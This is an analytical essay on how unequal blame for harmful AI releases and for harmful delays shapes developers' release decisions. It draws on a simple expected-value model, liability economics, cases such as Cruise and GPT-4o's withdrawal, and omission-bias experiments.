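# Blame for releasing harmful AI and blame for holding back useful AI

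## The two ways a release decision can go wrong

A company that has built an AI system must decide who may use it, when, and with what limits. This release decision can go wrong in two ways. The company can make a harmful release, putting out a system that does more harm than good, or a harmful delay, where delaying, restricting or withholding a system does more harm than it prevents. If the two mistakes do equal damage, courts, regulators, customers and the company's own staff may not blame the company equally for them, and it is unclear whether they should.

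Suppose a company has trained a model that gives medical advice, and a million people would use it in its first year. If the model works as the company hopes, it will send 1,000 of them to a doctor in time to treat an illness they would have ignored. It will also wrongly reassure 50 others, who will suffer serious harm they would otherwise have avoided. The company cannot be sure of any of this before release. Its tests may have missed a fault, perhaps in how the model handles drug doses, that would make it help only 50 people and injure 1,000.

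### The choices open to a developer

Release is rarely a matter of yes or no. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked the options in six steps. They run from a system that nobody outside the company can touch, through staged release, use on the company's own servers, use through a programming interface and downloading, to publication of everything including the training data. Each step towards openness makes a system easier for outsiders to study and harder for its maker to control. For questions of blame a coarser list will do:

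- Full release. Anybody may use everything the model can do. If the company also lets people download the model, it cannot take it back.
- Release with limits. Anybody may use the model, but the company blocks some requests or passes them to a weaker model. The medical model might discuss symptoms and refuse to discuss doses.
- Restricted access. The company gives the model, or some of its abilities, only to users it has vetted, such as hospitals.
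- Delay. The company waits, or releases in stages, while it tests further. In 2019 OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners.
- No release. The company keeps the model to itself or abandons it.

A company can take more than one of these options at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, routed questions on cybersecurity and most questions on biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those limits lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

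Outsiders also cannot tell a delay with no end date from a decision not to release. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release it.

Releasing a model also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. A medical model with similar hardware needs might reach large hospitals but not most patients. In nearly all these arrangements the developer decides who gets what access, though *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead.

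### Four outcomes

Reduce the choice to releasing or holding back, and the medical model has four possible outcomes.

| | The model works as hoped | The model has the hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases it | Beneficial release: 1,000 people get treatment in time, 50 suffer injuries | Harmful release: 50 people get treatment in time, 1,000 suffer injuries |
| The company holds it back | Harmful delay: 1,000 people miss treatment, 50 escape injury | Justified restraint: 50 people miss treatment, 1,000 escape injury |

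Even the beneficial release injures fifty people. They and their families can blame the company as strongly as the victims of the faulty model would, and none of them can tell from a single case whether the model does good overall. If the company holds the model back, nobody uses it or collects data on it, so the company never learns whether its decision prevented a thousand injuries or a thousand recoveries. Restricted access, such as a trial in a few hospitals, would provide some of the missing evidence.

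### Victims with names and victims without

Suppose the model tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion, and he dies that night. A saved conversation links his death to the company that made the model. If the company never releases the model, a woman who would have asked it about a changing mole may put off seeing a doctor until the cancer has spread. Neither she, her family nor the company will know that the model would have sent her to a clinic.

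The man is an identifiable victim, a named person whose injury others can trace to a cause. The woman is a statistical victim, counted only in an estimate, if anyone makes one. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this contrast in 1968. He wrote that many strangers would send small change for an operation to keep a six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but few would be moved by a loss of hospital funding that slightly raised the number of preventable deaths.

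Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, separated four differences between identified and statistical victims. We have vivid details about the identified victim, her death is certain unless someone steps in, she makes up the whole group at risk rather than a tiny share of it, and we judge her case after the dangerous event rather than before. In their two studies, where people judged written scenarios, the victim's share of the group at risk was the most important cause of the effect. Timing bears most directly on blame, though. Jenni and Loewenstein argue that people can readily assign responsibility after the event but hardly at all before it.

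This research mostly concerns willingness to help victims, which is different from blaming whoever hurt them. Even for helping, the effect is inconsistent. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports that in two out of three vaccine-allocation experiments, identifying a single recipient made no difference or made people less willing to help.

Another reason for the imbalance is that the harm an AI does is more likely to be discovered than the good. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) considers radiologists who use AI to help read scans. If the AI leads a radiologist to miss a cancer she would have caught unaided, the missed diagnosis sets off a review, and the reviewers will probably notice the AI's role. If the AI leads her to find a cancer she would have missed, nobody has a reason to review the correct diagnosis. For illustration,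 the paper puts the chance of discovery at 80% for the error and 1% for the rescue. A tool can therefore benefit patients and still leave the clinic worse off. The figures are assumptions, but the reasoning seems sound, and it applies to unreleased models as well as to those already in use.

Lehner and Yeo's real-world example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi service. A September 2023 report found that Cruise cars in San Francisco were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed the victim into a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over. California took away Cruise's licence, and GM withdrew the taxis everywhere. Lehner and Yeo read this as one injury overriding a large net benefit. The example is imperfect because California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting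 safety information.

Some harmful releases can't be traced this way, since, as Solaiman points out, outsiders may struggle to link harm to a particular system. A medical model that made many people slightly worse at judging their own symptoms would produce statistical victims, just as a delay does.

### Acts, omissions and what counts as normal

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish harmful acts, also called commissions, from omissions, which are failures to do something that would have prevented harm or brought benefit. Releasing a harmful system is an act, and delaying or withholding a useful one is an omission. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful omission.

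The Decision Lab's *Why don't we pull the trolley lever?* illustrates omission bias with an early experiment about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. The player can recommend the dressing or keep quiet when the opponent orders it. Many people judge the recommendation worse, although the opponent falls ill either way. It is disputed how strong this tendency is and whether it should be called a bias. People also show an opposite tendency, action bias, which is a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

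Classifying a decision as an act or an omission requires a baseline, a view of what would normally happen. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that the distinction matters much morally. In The Decision Lab's summary, he held that an omission differs from an act mainly because there are many ways to leave a lever alone and few ways to pull it. Release decisions give his doubt some practical force. Withholding a medical model that the company has never offered looks like doing nothing, but switching it off once a million people rely on it looks like an act. People go without the same advice in both cases, but after a shutdown the victims are identifiable, because they know what they lost and the company took it from them on a particular day.

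OpenAI was criticised for withdrawing a model that users valued when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in its chatbot ChatGPT in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, describes users who had built their working routines around GPT-4o and wrote about its removal as though someone had taken away a trusted colleague. Users also objected to how OpenAI handled the withdrawal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) identifies themes in the protesters' posts that include notice periods, whether replacements were ready, and the company's changes to the model's behaviour through routing and safety mechanisms.

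Limiting a model can also look like an act, especially when the limit is secret. At its launch, Fable 5 openly passed sensitive requests to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling users. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, yet Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the backlash centred on it. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Within about a day Anthropic apologised and partly changed course. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the model would still refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker one, but would now tell the user. We can't tell from this episode how much of the anger came from the lost help, since critics also objected to the deception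 and to a leading company handicapping its competitors.

The baseline for judging a company can change even if the company does nothing. If every other chatbot gives medical advice, a company whose chatbot refuses may have to explain a choice that nobody would have noticed a year earlier.

### Three separate questions

Experiments and court records can help settle whether people blame the two mistakes unequally, but no experiment can answer the moral question of whether they should. Jenni and Loewenstein found a similar moral disagreement among scholars about the priority we give to identifiable victims, which some deplored as irrational and others praised as humane. Someone can accept every finding on omission bias and still think that a company owes more to the people it injures than to the people it fails to help.

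Proof that people blame harmful acts more heavily than harmful omissions would not show that developers are too cautious, because how unequal blame affects their decisions is a separate factual question. A developer may expect far more blame for a harmful release than for a harmful delay and still release too early because it stands to earn so much by being first.

### Who can punish a developer

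Courts judge after the event and can make a company pay a person it has injured. Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist missed. The defence argued that only someone who already knew where the tumour was could have seen it on the image, but the plaintiff still won more than $800,000. If a company holds back the medical model, a patient who never had it would struggle even to show that its absence hurt her.

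Regulators can restrict a model quickly and with little explanation. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company shut off both models for every customer and later restored them.

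Customers punish companies for both errors. They abandon a product that hurts them, but they will also protest when a company removes one they like, as GPT-4o's users did. Investors can withdraw their money after an accident, as GM did when it gave up on self-driving taxis about a year after the Cruise crash. But they also want revenue, which a company can't earn from a model it hasn't released.

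Some staff push for more caution and others for fewer restrictions. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers voiced the concerns behind the GPT-6.1 Astra delay, while Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, attacked Fable 5's limits for obstructing research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Rivals can also take a slow company's users. A developer that spends an extra year testing its medical model may find that most of its patients have settled on another company's.

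## How unequal blame changes the decision: a simple model

A developer deciding whether to release a system has to weigh how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. A short formula does this exactly, and one addition to it shows the effect of unequal blame.

### The release rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system is harmful. Releasing a harmful system costs people *H*. Releasing a good one brings them *B*, so holding a good one back costs them *B*. If we count holding back as zero, the average value of releasing is

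(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

This is above zero, and release is the right choice, when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a good system would bring benefits worth 100 and a harmful one would do damage worth 400. The threshold risk of harm is 100/500, or 20%. At a risk of 15%, releasing is worth 85 − 60 = 25. At a risk of 25%, it is worth 75 − 100 = −25, so the developer should hold the system back.

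The formula doesn't specify how to measure *B* and *H*. For the medical model described earlier, *B* and *H* are both 950 (1,000 less 50) if one timely treatment counts as much as one injury, so the company should release the model as long as a fault is less likely than not. Many people would find that rule reckless. Anyone who thinks injuring a patient is worse than failing to help one can give injuries more weight, which lowers the threshold.

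*H* should also include only the harm that release adds. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model that people can use for both good and ill delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. If criminals will have a comparable model in six months anyway, holding this one back prevents six months of their crimes. *B* shrinks in the same way when a rival already offers the same help.

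### When the developer bears only part of the consequences

Let *a* be the share of the harm that comes back to the developer as damages, fines, lost customers or a ruined reputation. Let *b* be the share of the benefit that the developer gains by releasing a good system and gives up by holding it back. Blame for a harmful delay adds to *b*, because it makes holding back more costly. A developer that looks only to its own interests releases when

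*p* < (*b* × *B*) / (*b* × *B* + *a* × *H*)

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and gains a tenth of the benefit still has a threshold of 20%, because equal shares cancel out. Weak incentives alone therefore don't distort the choice, but unequal shares do. An exposed developer, which bears all of the harm but gains only a quarter of the benefit, has a threshold of 25/(25 + 400), or about 6%. It will refuse to release a system with a 15% risk, even though the public would be better off with the release. A sheltered developer, which gains all of the benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm, has a threshold of 100/(100 + 100), or 50%. It will release a system with a 40% risk, at an average loss to the public of 100.

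So even when people blame harmful releases more than harmful delays, the model can produce too much caution or too little, depending on how much the developer stands to gain.

The share *a* can exceed one if the blame hurts a decision-maker more than the harm hurts the victims. Lehner and Yeo count blame as an extra loss in their radiology example. They put the average value of a diagnosis at 0.18 without AI and 0.40 with it. In their made-up figures, the AI causes a missed cancer in 1% of cases and finds one that the radiologist would have missed in 2.5%. An AI-caused miss carries an added penalty of 30 and usually comes to light, while a rescue earns a credit of 5 that the clinic almost never receives. Once they include blame, using the AI is worth only about 0.15 to the clinic, less than the 0.18 without it. Halving the penalty would raise that value to about 0.27, enough to make using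 the AI the better choice for the clinic.

A company's profit also may not rise with the public benefit. Commey describes a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus whatever share of the harm it bears, and finds that the laboratory can restrict a model too much or too little. A company that sells access to a closed model may restrict it too much to protect its subscriptions and its hold over users. Another may publish a model too freely because doing so undercuts a competitor or sets a technical standard, while people outside the company bear the harm from misuse.

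### Adding a test

Most developers have a third choice, which is to wait and learn more. Suppose a test delays release long enough to use up 15 of the 100 units of benefit. It catches 60% of harmful systems, and good systems always pass. With a 15% risk, the calculation runs as follows:

- Releasing now is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25.
- After the test, a good system brings 85 instead of 100. The chance of a good system is 85%, so this part is worth 0.85 × 85 = 72.25.
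- The test misses 40% of harmful systems, so the expected harm is 0.15 × 0.40 × 400 = 24.
- Testing first is therefore worth 72.25 − 24 = 48.25.

Testing nearly doubles the value of the decision. With these numbers, it beats immediate release at any risk above about 6% and makes release worthwhile up to a risk of about 35%. A test that also rejected one good system in ten would still be worth about 41 units. But at a 15% risk, immediate release is better for the company if the delay uses up more than about 42 of the 100 units of benefit.

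Unequal shares change who will run the test. The table shows what each choice is worth at the same 15% risk, first to the public and then to the two developers.

| | Release now | Test, then release if it passes | Never release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 25 | 48.25 | 0 | Test |
| Exposed developer (all of the harm, a quarter of the benefit) | −38.75 | −5.94 | 0 | Never release |
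| Sheltered developer (a quarter of the harm, all of the benefit) | 70 | 66.25 | 0 | Release now |

The sheltered developer skips a test that the public badly wants. The test would prevent an average of 36 in harm, but the developer would have borne only 9 of that, and it would lose 12.75 from the delay. The exposed developer won't release the system even if it passes the test.

### Why developers don't collect the whole benefit

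Courts routinely make people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, but they seldom make anyone pay for a benefit they didn't ask for. Porat (2009), in *Private Production of Public Goods*, gives the example of a landowner who could put up a building for 15. It would be worth 10 to him and another 10 to his neighbours. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but he will build only if the neighbours contribute at least 5, and each of them would rather let the others pay. A court might order him to compensate the neighbours if the building harmed them, but it would almost never order them to compensate him for the benefit. There are exceptions, such as a doctor who may charge for treating an unconscious stranger.

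Porat thinks the law has a practical reason for this. Without liability, people would have no reason to limit the harm they do to others. If they instead needed every possible victim's consent in advance, any one person could veto a useful activity. The law avoids both problems by letting people go ahead and making them pay for wrongful harm. Benefactors need nobody's permission, so even if they go unpaid, the worst result is that some worthwhile projects never go ahead, which he considers less serious than the veto. He would still make recipients pay in some cases, if courts could value the benefit reliably. Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci's *Negative liability* (2009) also notes that, in theory, those who gain should pay those who produce the benefits. It attributes the lack of a general rule to problems of intent, incentives and evidence. Evidence would be a serious obstacle for AI, because a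 company would struggle to prove how many people its model had helped.

An AI developer is better placed than the landowner, because it can charge its users, and delay can cost it a lot of revenue. But a patient who pays $20 for advice that saves her life keeps nearly all of the benefit, and her children and employer, who also benefit, pay nothing. That keeps *b* below one, but it doesn't by itself make the developer too cautious, because *a* may be even lower.

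### Why developers don't pay for the whole harm

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes two ways an injurer can avoid paying for the harm it causes. In the "disappearing defendant" problem, victims never bring the injurer to court. In the "judgment proof" problem, they do, but the injurer can't pay in full. A company with assets of 100 that does 400 of damage can lose only 100, a quarter of the harm. That makes it the sheltered developer, with a threshold of 50%.

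*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to start-ups that sell automated legal help. A small company can serve thousands of people cheaply, and one systematic error could injure many of them at once. The economist Steven Shavell, whom the paper cites, argued that such a company will ignore any liability beyond its assets. Many of these firms also limit their liability in their terms of service, and customers who chose AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer can rarely afford to sue.

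For the largest developers, the problem begins at much higher sums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could cover that much themselves. Trout doubted that AI start-ups could, although the biggest have grown enormously since his 2025 figures. Insurers almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the subject, but he thought inability to pay does less to weaken safety at the major developers than other pressures, including the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders.

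The two gaps have opposite effects on a company's caution and may apply to different events. A large company will probably pay for an ordinary injury and be heavily blamed for it, while much of the benefit goes to others. That could make it too cautious about small harms. But it can't lose more than everything it has, so it may be too careless about catastrophes.

### Officials who avoid complaints

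Public officials don't collect profits or pay damages, but they do have reputations to protect. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who must be either tough or generous towards an electricity company. Only the company knows its true costs. It lets the regulator know that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong, but say nothing about a generous one. Able regulators still follow the evidence. Less able ones, who know they make more mistakes, are sometimes generous regardless of the evidence, because nobody will expose a decision that was wrongly generous.

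Leaver tested this on US state utility commissions. She found that longer terms of office went with more price reviews when companies' costs were falling, and with lower household bills. This fits the idea that regulators feared criticism that might hurt their next job application, in which case longer terms should make these reviews more common. If companies had simply won regulators over with favours, longer terms should have made the reviews rarer, since regulators who stay longer are easier to win over.

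Fear of complaints can make officials too strict or too lenient, depending on who can spot a mistake and make trouble over it. People often assume it makes them too strict, and drug approval is the usual example. In Leaver's model, regulators are too lenient because the company is the one that complains. An official who wrongly allows an AI system may face injured people and their families, while one who wrongly blocks it faces the developer, which knows the system better than anyone and can complain loudly, even if the patients who would have benefited never hear of it.

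### Putting numbers on delay

A few researchers have tried to estimate *B* and *H* for real technologies. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, did so for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compares road deaths under two policies. One allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios with different rates of adoption and improvement. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In the worst case, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

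The result depends partly on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road. It also assumes that the cars really are 10% safer when released, so the risk that release does net harm is close to zero. A real company would have to establish that margin before release, and a small measurement error could make a slightly more dangerous car look slightly safer. The cars must also stay on the road long enough to improve, and Cruise's did not.

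Blame would be a problem even if RAND is right. If cars that are 10% safer replaced every human driver, there would still be roughly 90 deaths for every 100 today. The manufacturers could face lawsuits over all 90, and nobody could identify the ten people the cars had saved.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI far more capable than people. He assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. In the release rule, *H* is the 40 years that people would lose and *B* is the 1,360 they would gain. The threshold is therefore 1,360/1,400, or 97%, and by this reasoning any lower risk of extinction is worth taking.

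The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33%. Bostrom also recommended waiting in some cases. When he let safety research reduce the risk over time, the best delay was usually less than ten years, though it was longer when the risk began very high and fell slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan was to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launch, because researchers would learn fastest once they could study the finished system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a more limited case for late pauses. In its model, postponing a period of safety research helps only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Postponing it also leaves no protection against earlier dangers.

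The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, because Bostrom favoured a pause before launch but found it best in several scenarios to speed up development before the pause.

A larger problem is that he counted only people now alive. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he acknowledged that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If we value those lost lives at 10,000 years for each person alive today, *H* rises from 40 to 10,040 and the threshold falls from 97% to about 12%, unless success would also add to the lives of future people. This is another case of a decision-maker who bears only part of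 the harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

### The case for going slowly

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and could spread to every sector of the economy. It may also turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If, for illustration, the risk that the technology is harmful starts at 15%, and its harm has an even chance of coming to light in any year, the risk falls to about 8% after one year without a disaster and about 4% after two.

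The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually. Society starts where the possible damage is smallest and moves into a more dangerous sector only when the immediate gain there exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In most cases adoption is slow at first and speeds up later. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie in the future, a short delay gives up little. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast, just as the sheltered developer skips its test. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

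All of this assumes that society learns as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Joshua Gans, another economist, disputes it. In his paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people discover harm only through use, and they are more likely to discover it when more people use the system.

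The earlier numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose a system lasts for two equal periods, with a benefit of 100 or a harm of 400 in each. Full release in the first period reveals for certain whether the system is harmful, so the developer can withdraw a harmful one before the second. A good system then brings a benefit of 200 in total, while a harmful one does 400 of damage. This raises the threshold from 20% to 200/600, or 33%. Learning through use can therefore justify releasing a system that would be too risky to release for a single period.

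If the developer can't withdraw the system, a harmful one does damage in both periods and the threshold for full release drops back. A limited release may then be better than both full release and waiting. In Gans's model, the developer's best choice at a 15% risk is to start with about 70% of users, assuming that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of people who have access, though the exact figure means little. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a related point about businesses that adopt AI. A firm that waits can still deploy later, but it can learn how the technology would work in its own organisation only by running a pilot.

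Gans may be the better guide for some systems, and Acemoglu and Lensman for others. It might take wide use to reveal that a medical model slightly worsens patients' judgement, but the company can withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own servers. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make weapons without releasing it to the public, and the company can't take back a model that it has let people download.

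## Experiments on how people judge harmful acts and harmful omissions

Unequal blame can distort a release decision only if people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. Psychologists have tested whether they do since the 1980s. They usually describe a harm, vary whether someone caused it by acting or allowed it by doing nothing, and ask people to judge that person, set a penalty or make the choice themselves. The stories are about tennis players, vaccines and medicines, but two of the studies resemble a release decision. One is about penalties for companies, and the other is about whether a drug should be on sale.

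### The same harm by speaking and by keeping quiet

The salad-dressing story comes from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), in which 57 paid students read it. John, the tennis player, wants his opponent to fall ill and lose the final, so he either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet when the opponent orders it. The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible). Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence less harshly than his recommendation, and only one rated it more harshly. In a second story, a witness to a car crash either lies to the police to protect a neighbour or lets them charge the wrong driver. Here 68% rated silence less harshly and nobody rated it more harshly. Among students who rated the act and the silence differently, the average gap was about 28 points.

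The students also imagined themselves on a jury, deciding what John should pay his opponent. Thirty-four wanted him to pay more if he had recommended the dressing, 14 wanted the same award either way, and none wanted him to pay more for keeping quiet.

Somebody who speaks up may seem to want the harm more than somebody who stays silent. In a second experiment, John is therefore about to recommend the dressing in the silent ending too, but his opponent orders it first. Of 36 students, 33 agreed that his intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 (30%) still judged the recommendation worse, compared with 65% in the first experiment, and nobody judged the silence worse. Beliefs about intention may explain part of the first result, but the drop could also come from other changes, since the researchers asked the question differently and left out how the match ended.

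Extra blame for harmful acts would matter less if people gave matching credit for helpful ones. In a third experiment, a mechanic can switch a runaway train between a track with three workers and a track with two. Twenty-one of 32 students thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it heading for them, and none thought the opposite. But only ten thought it better to switch the train towards the two men than to leave it heading for them, and nine thought it worse. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports later experiments in which the preference for omissions shrank or reversed when the act led to the better of two outcomes.

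Spranca and colleagues also asked 48 students to imagine making the decision themselves. In one version, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would prevent that but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Other versions swapped the two figures. When the students played a physician, they rated the more dangerous treatment worse on average (−52) than the more dangerous inaction (−38). They preferred the riskier inaction in 13% of comparisons and the riskier treatment in only 2%. One student who chose the greater risk explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

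### How much risk people accept from a vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, measured how much extra danger people will accept to avoid causing harm themselves. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

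Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should accept any rate below 10 from the vaccine. Most people set their limit well below nine. The reluctant people would accept about five on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

Someone who accepts five deaths from the vaccine to prevent ten from the disease counts each vaccine death as heavily as two disease deaths. In the release rule's first example, the same weighting would lower the highest acceptable risk of harm from 20% to about 11% (100/900).

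Two variations on the vaccine question are relevant to AI. People were more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that some children belonged to a group at special risk from the vaccine, although no test could identify those children and the overall risk was unchanged. They were much less reluctant when they heard that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. The people harmed by an AI release are rarely just those who would have been harmed without it. The fifty people whom the imaginary medical model wrongly reassures, for example, are mostly not the people it sends to a doctor in time.

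Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed whether such answers reveal a general bias. They argued, there and in later work, that naming an acceptable death rate is harder and less natural than choosing whether to vaccinate. People may also hold fixed beliefs about matters of life and death, and refuse any vaccine that can kill, no matter what the disease would do.

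Some evidence comes from real decisions. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist vaccination. But readers of such a magazine are hardly typical parents, and existing distrust of the vaccine might have influenced their answers.

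### Penalties for companies

In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law*, Baron and Ritov (1993) studied judgments about companies rather than individuals. Tort law governs injured people's claims for compensation. Students, retired judges, economists and others read about hypothetical injuries and decided what the victim should receive and what the injurer should pay. In some cases the government paid the compensation and collected the penalty, so participants could award the victim a large sum without charging the company the same amount.

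One comparison was between an injury from a birth-control product and an injury that happened because a company had not marketed a safer one. The second company resembles an AI developer that holds back a medical model safer than whatever patients use now. Baron and Ritov pointed out in their 1994 paper that, in a similar pair of cases, American law held drug makers liable for harm from vaccines, even well-made, compulsory ones, but not for harm from failing to produce a vaccine.

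A penalty for selling a harmful product may push the company to make it safer, or to stop selling it and leave customers with something worse. A penalty for not marketing a safer product might lead the company to market it. Someone who wanted to prevent future injuries would consider these effects when setting a penalty, but the people in the 1993 study generally didn't. The deterrent effect of a penalty made little difference to the amount they chose, so they seem to have based it on what they thought the company deserved.

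In the release model, a penalty improves decisions only if it brings the developer's share of the harm closer to its share of the benefit. Judges or jurors who ignore how a penalty will affect future decisions could achieve this only by luck, so liability may not balance the errors of releasing harmful AI and holding back useful AI.

People also chose larger penalties when the money went directly to the victim than when it went to the government. If that holds for AI, it adds to the imbalance, because a harmful release often leaves a victim who can be paid, while a harmful delay usually doesn't.

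### Approving a drug when you have to answer for it

The experiment closest to a release decision is in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994). They asked participants to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market, and varied its expected benefits, its risk of side effects, and whether it was already on sale. Some participants felt that they would have to answer for their judgement.

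People accepted a drug more readily when its benefits were larger and its risks smaller. But they were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on the market and they were accountable for the decision. When an unreleased drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

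Having to justify the decision made people more likely to avoid it, even though it also made them think about the problem in more complex ways, recognising competing considerations and trying to connect them.

Waiting can be sensible when it brings new information, as a good safety test does, but handing the choice to a colleague brings none, and the delay does harm. For example, if a hypothetical drug would save 300 people a year and kill 100, delaying its approval by six months would prevent 50 deaths and allow 150.

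Tetlock and Boettger explain the result by two pressures that strengthen each other. The first is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Approving a new drug imposes a loss on the people it injures, while refusing it only denies a gain to the people it would have cured. The second is fear of blame. The people injured form an identifiable group, and an accountable official can expect them to complain. Tetlock and Boettger did not conclude that the official is simply irrational, because a choice that looks irrational within one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another.

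People tolerate more risk from a drug already on sale, for which doing nothing means leaving it on the market. So the experiment partly measures attachment to the status quo, which overlaps with omission bias. Baron and Ritov describe attempts to separate the two. In their earlier experiments, people favoured giving up the status quo when keeping it required action, which suggests that they mainly wanted to avoid acting. But a study by Maurice Schweitzer found some attachment to the status quo even when every option required action.

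The pressure on accountable officials doesn't always favour safety. An official who hesitates to approve a risky new AI model may hesitate just as long to withdraw one that millions of people already use.

### How large the difference is

In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 49 results from 21 samples in 13 articles in a meta-analysis. They found an average effect of *g* = 0.45, meaning that average responses to acts and omissions differed by 0.45 standard deviations, a little less than half the typical spread of people's responses.

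An effect of 0.45 is moderate. If judgements follow a bell curve, it means that a randomly chosen person judging a harmful act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person judging the matching omission about 62% of the time. With no omission bias, the figure would be 50%. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, or about 54% to 71% on the same scale.

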